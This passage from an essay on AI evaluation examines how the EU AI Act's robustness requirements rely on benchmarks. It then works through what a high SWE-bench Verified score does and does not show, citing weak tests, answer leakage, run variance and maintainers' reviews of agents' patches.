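Some of these judgements will soon have legal consequences. The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Under Article 15, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no pass mark and names no benchmark, as the Commission's *Article 15* page shows. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. Providers must also state a system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

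Because the requirement uses the word "appropriate", judging whether a system meets it is a decision inference. A benchmark might show that a CV sorter is 95% accurate and loses two points when applicants use an unusual layout. Whether that is appropriate depends on who gets wrongly rejected and whether anyone checks its decisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the law's terms with those of machine-learning research to help the people who will write the standards and benchmarks.

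The Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and therefore face additional duties. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that such a classification may mean little if the benchmarks don't measure the risk. Eriksson and colleagues, at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also urge policymakers to be cautious. Among other problems, they cite evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A regulator could therefore mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

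As of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. A company that wants to show "appropriate" robustness therefore still has to make its own argument about what to measure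 and why that is enough.

### The cost of validation

One objection is that few organizations have the resources to do all this. A small company would have to sample new data, label it, check for leaks, compare metrics and study its users, then repeat much of the work whenever the model changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka acknowledge that their method is demanding, and Salaudeen and colleagues consider it impractical to build a new evaluation for every claim.

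Researchers don't need to spread their effort evenly. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge that can fail at a single span, and advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest points. The company with the email program has little reason to investigate leakage, because its test emails are private, but good reason to worry about other clinics. Labelling 100 emails from one of them was enough to reveal a serious problem. Labelling another 1,200 from the original clinic would only have halved the margin of error on a number that didn't apply elsewhere.

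The standard of evidence can also rise with the stakes. Salaudeen and colleagues would require strict conditions and independent replication for a claim about medical triage, but much less for a claim about puzzle games. They recommend that stakeholders agree in advance on how much risk to accept. An imperfect benchmark can also support a modest claim. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a benchmark that is unsuitable as a measure of a broad ability can still be useful if it responds to a meaningful change. A developer could use one to check whether an update has made a model worse.

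This reply is convincing for most everyday claims, particularly since narrowing a claim requires no further tests. It is less convincing when the person choosing the weakest condition also profits from the claim. A company can spend its whole budget on a larger test set, which looks rigorous, and never check whether users behave as the test assumes. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that outside auditors and domain experts review the evidence and that the reasons for the decision be public, which is a sensible protection against this.

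It is harder to support a claim that serious failures are rare. If a system makes no serious mistakes in n independent test cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. A claim of fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 cases therefore requires about 30,000 such cases, all representative of real use, with no serious mistakes. Few organisations can collect that many for each new version of a model. Most can more realistically limit what the system can do, for example by having a person confirm each cancellation, and make a claim about the system and the person together.

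## A worked judgement on SWE-bench and robust software repair

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, and since 2024 AI developers have used it to show how well their models fix bugs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved 95.0% of the tasks, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents. Such a score supports a much narrower claim than that the model repairs software reliably, as Freiesleben and Zezulka's four steps show.

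### How SWE-bench Verified works

The tasks come from 12 popular open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. In each case, someone reported a problem (an issue), a developer wrote a code change to fix it (a patch), and the project's maintainers merged the patch into the software. The agent being tested receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own patch.

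OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark scores a patch. A program runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passed before the patch and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees neither set, and it resolves the task only if every test passes.

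The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the resulting set as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. In a sample of 95 tasks studied by the evaluation group METR (2026), the developers' own fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

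### The claim and its conditions

"Repairs software reliably" doesn't specify which software, what counts as a repair or how often the model has to succeed. It can reasonably be read to mean that, given an issue from any software project, the agent writes a patch that fixes the problem and that the maintainers would merge, about as often as its score suggests. The agent would also have to do this consistently when it repeats a task. "Agent" here means a model with its harness, because that is what the benchmark tests.

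| Condition | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests means the patch is correct | Wrong patches that pass, or correct ones that fail |
| The model hasn't already seen the answers | Fixes or task descriptions that it can recite |
| Results hold for other projects and languages | Lower scores on comparable issues elsewhere |
| Results hold on repeated runs | Tasks that the agent solves only some of the time |
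| Maintainers would accept the patch | Passing patches that maintainers turn down |

### Wrong patches that pass

Developers usually write tests for one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different fix. One Django task involves handing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches by AI agents left out the conversion and still passed, because the tests used only passwords that were already text.

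*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 wrote tests based on the issue, the developer's fix and the existing tests, then loosened any that demanded incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. The researchers also traced which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and had GPT-5 write tests for the lines that no test had yet run.

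The second stage was an adversarial check of the new tests. GPT-5 altered the developer's fix to produce plausible-looking patches that passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved the same as the developer's fix. If a wrong patch passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If an equivalent patch failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

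Yu and colleagues then re-tested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, drawn from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The agents' average resolve rate fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. The top-ranked agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

A stricter test can also reject a correct fix by requiring something peculiar to the developer's version. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them still did this. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above, but the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, about twice their proportional share. Without them, the average drop is 11.22 points, which is the safer figure because nobody outside the team checked the corrections.

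Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. The Django issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so an engineer might reasonably call that test too demanding. But two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others, so most of the drop probably reflects real mistakes.

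The researchers repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The agents' scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. The drop on the whole benchmark would be smaller, because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one agent had solved, and agents can't lose points on tasks that none of them solved. Still, the result shows that harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

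### Correct patches that fail, and leaked answers

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the issue. For example, a mathematics task described one problem, but its tests covered three.

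METR found less of this. Its reviewers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a failed patch for only one. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that were hard for a strong model, and because a patch can work correctly and still not be good enough to merge.

OpenAI's figures also make the highest scores look suspicious. If 59.4% of 138 tasks are flawed, that is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible to pass. A model that scores 95.0% fails only 25 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82. It could pass some of them by guessing well, if it knows how these projects usually name things. The other likely explanation is leaked answers, for which there is direct evidence.

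OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in version 4.1.

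These examples show that leakage happened and that it can help a model pass an unfair test, but not how many points it adds to any model's score. OpenAI concludes that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. This is plausible, but a good estimate of the effect would require new issues of the same kind and difficulty.

### Other projects and languages

Four Anthropic models have scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in R&D World's table from June 2026.

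| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |

The ranking transfers perfectly, but the scores drop. We can't attribute the whole drop to the language, because Pro's tasks are also larger, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files.

Pro has its own faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, software engineers judged 34.1% broken, and a review led by AI agents found 27.4%. Some broken tasks are too hard to pass, and others are too easy because their tests barely check the requested feature. A score of 80% on Pro is therefore not a sound estimate of how often a model succeeds on larger tasks.

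*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is much broader, with 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages. Experts wrote the tasks, and Pigott checked before release that the reference solution got full marks and the untouched code got none. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. However, Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines, so the scores are little evidence of how well a model would make a 17-line fix in a language other than Python.

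Code that was never public is even further from SWE-bench. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code that the company licensed from businesses, with tasks such as charging the right tax on invoices. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%. Each agent had eight runs on each of only ten tasks, so the margin of error is between 11 and 30 points, depending on how much an agent's results vary within a task. Fable's lead could easily be chance, and Fable was 17 points behind Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

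These comparisons are good evidence that a Verified score doesn't carry over to larger jobs. But none of them changes the project or the language while keeping the difficulty the same, so how well the score carries over to small bugs in, say, a Java project remains an open question. The wording of the issue could also matter. It did for the older models that Ghosh Paul and colleagues tested on Java tasks, and Verified gives only one wording of each issue.

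### Repeated runs

Most papers report a score from a single run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

This makes similar agents hard to compare. The five best agents in Yu and colleagues' study originally scored within 2.4 points of one another, so their order may have been partly luck even before the new tests changed it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a related study of coding agents, cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point one.

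A few points of noise wouldn't matter much for a claim that an agent resolves "most" tasks. But a stable total can hide unstable results on individual tasks, as it did with reworded questions, and a user who submits one bug needs the agent to succeed on that task. *AgentLens* (2026), a different coding benchmark, includes a test in which the same agent attempted 32 cases five times. Its overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The agent was a mid-range model chosen because it was somewhat erratic, so stronger models may be more consistent. Even so, they still don't solve hard tasks reliably. On 80 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full marks in all five runs.

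### Review by maintainers

METR tested the last condition directly. It hired four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

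Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68%. METR used this as the standard for a good patch:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets 50%. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected.

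On average, the merge rate was 24.2 points lower than the resolve rate with the adjustment and 34.9 points lower without it. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment is less certain than it looks because it relies on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Even a gap of about 16 points is large, and the gap appeared in all three projects.

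Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code or not following the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. The faulty patches support Yu and colleagues' finding with different evidence, because experts on the project found the mistakes. They also make the two results overlap, so an evaluator shouldn't subtract both from a model's score.

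METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents to pass.

The models in METR's study are now more than a year old, but newer ones still score much lower when quality counts. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score for each model and a "tasteful" score that also takes design into account. GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 on the basic score, 56.8% to 46.5%, but trailed it on the tasteful score, 15.9% to 29.1%. The tasteful score is weaker evidence than a maintainer's opinion because an automated judge contributes to it. Still, someone choosing a model by test results alone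 could well have picked the one that leaves more work for reviewers.

### How developers treat the benchmark in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, after top scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and the audit had found the broken tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic kept reporting scores on both benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.7, and noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised.

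Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This would be more useful than moving to a new benchmark each time an old one stops being useful. It isn't yet possible for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI published its overall findings but not the list of broken tasks.

Recent launches rely more on newer tests. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from the coding agent company Cognition, compares eight models on five coding benchmarks, and neither Verified nor Pro is among them. One of the five, Cognition's own FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3% on it and GPT-6.2 Sol 43.8%. Claude Fable 5.2, introduced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 49.1% and GPT-6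 Astra 42.8%, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best current models are therefore far from 95% on a test that matches the original claim more closely. FrontierCode's tasks differ from Verified's, however, so these scores don't mean that half of a model's Verified patches are unmergeable.

### The strongest claim the evidence supports

An agent with a high SWE-bench Verified score can often write a working patch for a small, clearly reported problem in a popular Python project, but someone who knows the project should review the patch before merging it.

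"Often" is deliberately vague. The 30 leading agents of late 2025 resolved about 59% of these tasks under stricter tests, but nobody has published the same figure for the models that score 95%, and leakage makes it risky to apply either number to future bugs. The new claim also leaves out other languages, private code and consistency across runs, because a Verified score provides too little evidence about them.

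A developer who wants to claim more needs other measurements.

| Measurement | Stronger claim it could support |
|---|---|
| The current model's score on strengthened tests, after outside engineers have checked that each test follows from the issue | Patches that pass are nearly always correct |
| Issues reported after the model's training, from projects outside the original 12 and in several languages, with fixes of similar size | The score holds for new bugs elsewhere |
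| At least five runs of every task, with the share solved in all of them | The agent is consistent on a given bug |
| Blind review by maintainers, mixed with human patches and allowing one round of revision | Maintainers would merge the agent's work as readily as a colleague's |

All four measurements can use the issues in the second row, which keeps the cost down. Maintainers' time will probably cost the most. A company can begin with a sample of patches from its own projects.

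Letting an agent merge patches without review would also require evidence about rare, serious failures. For a program that handles payments, that could mean testing thousands of representative patches.
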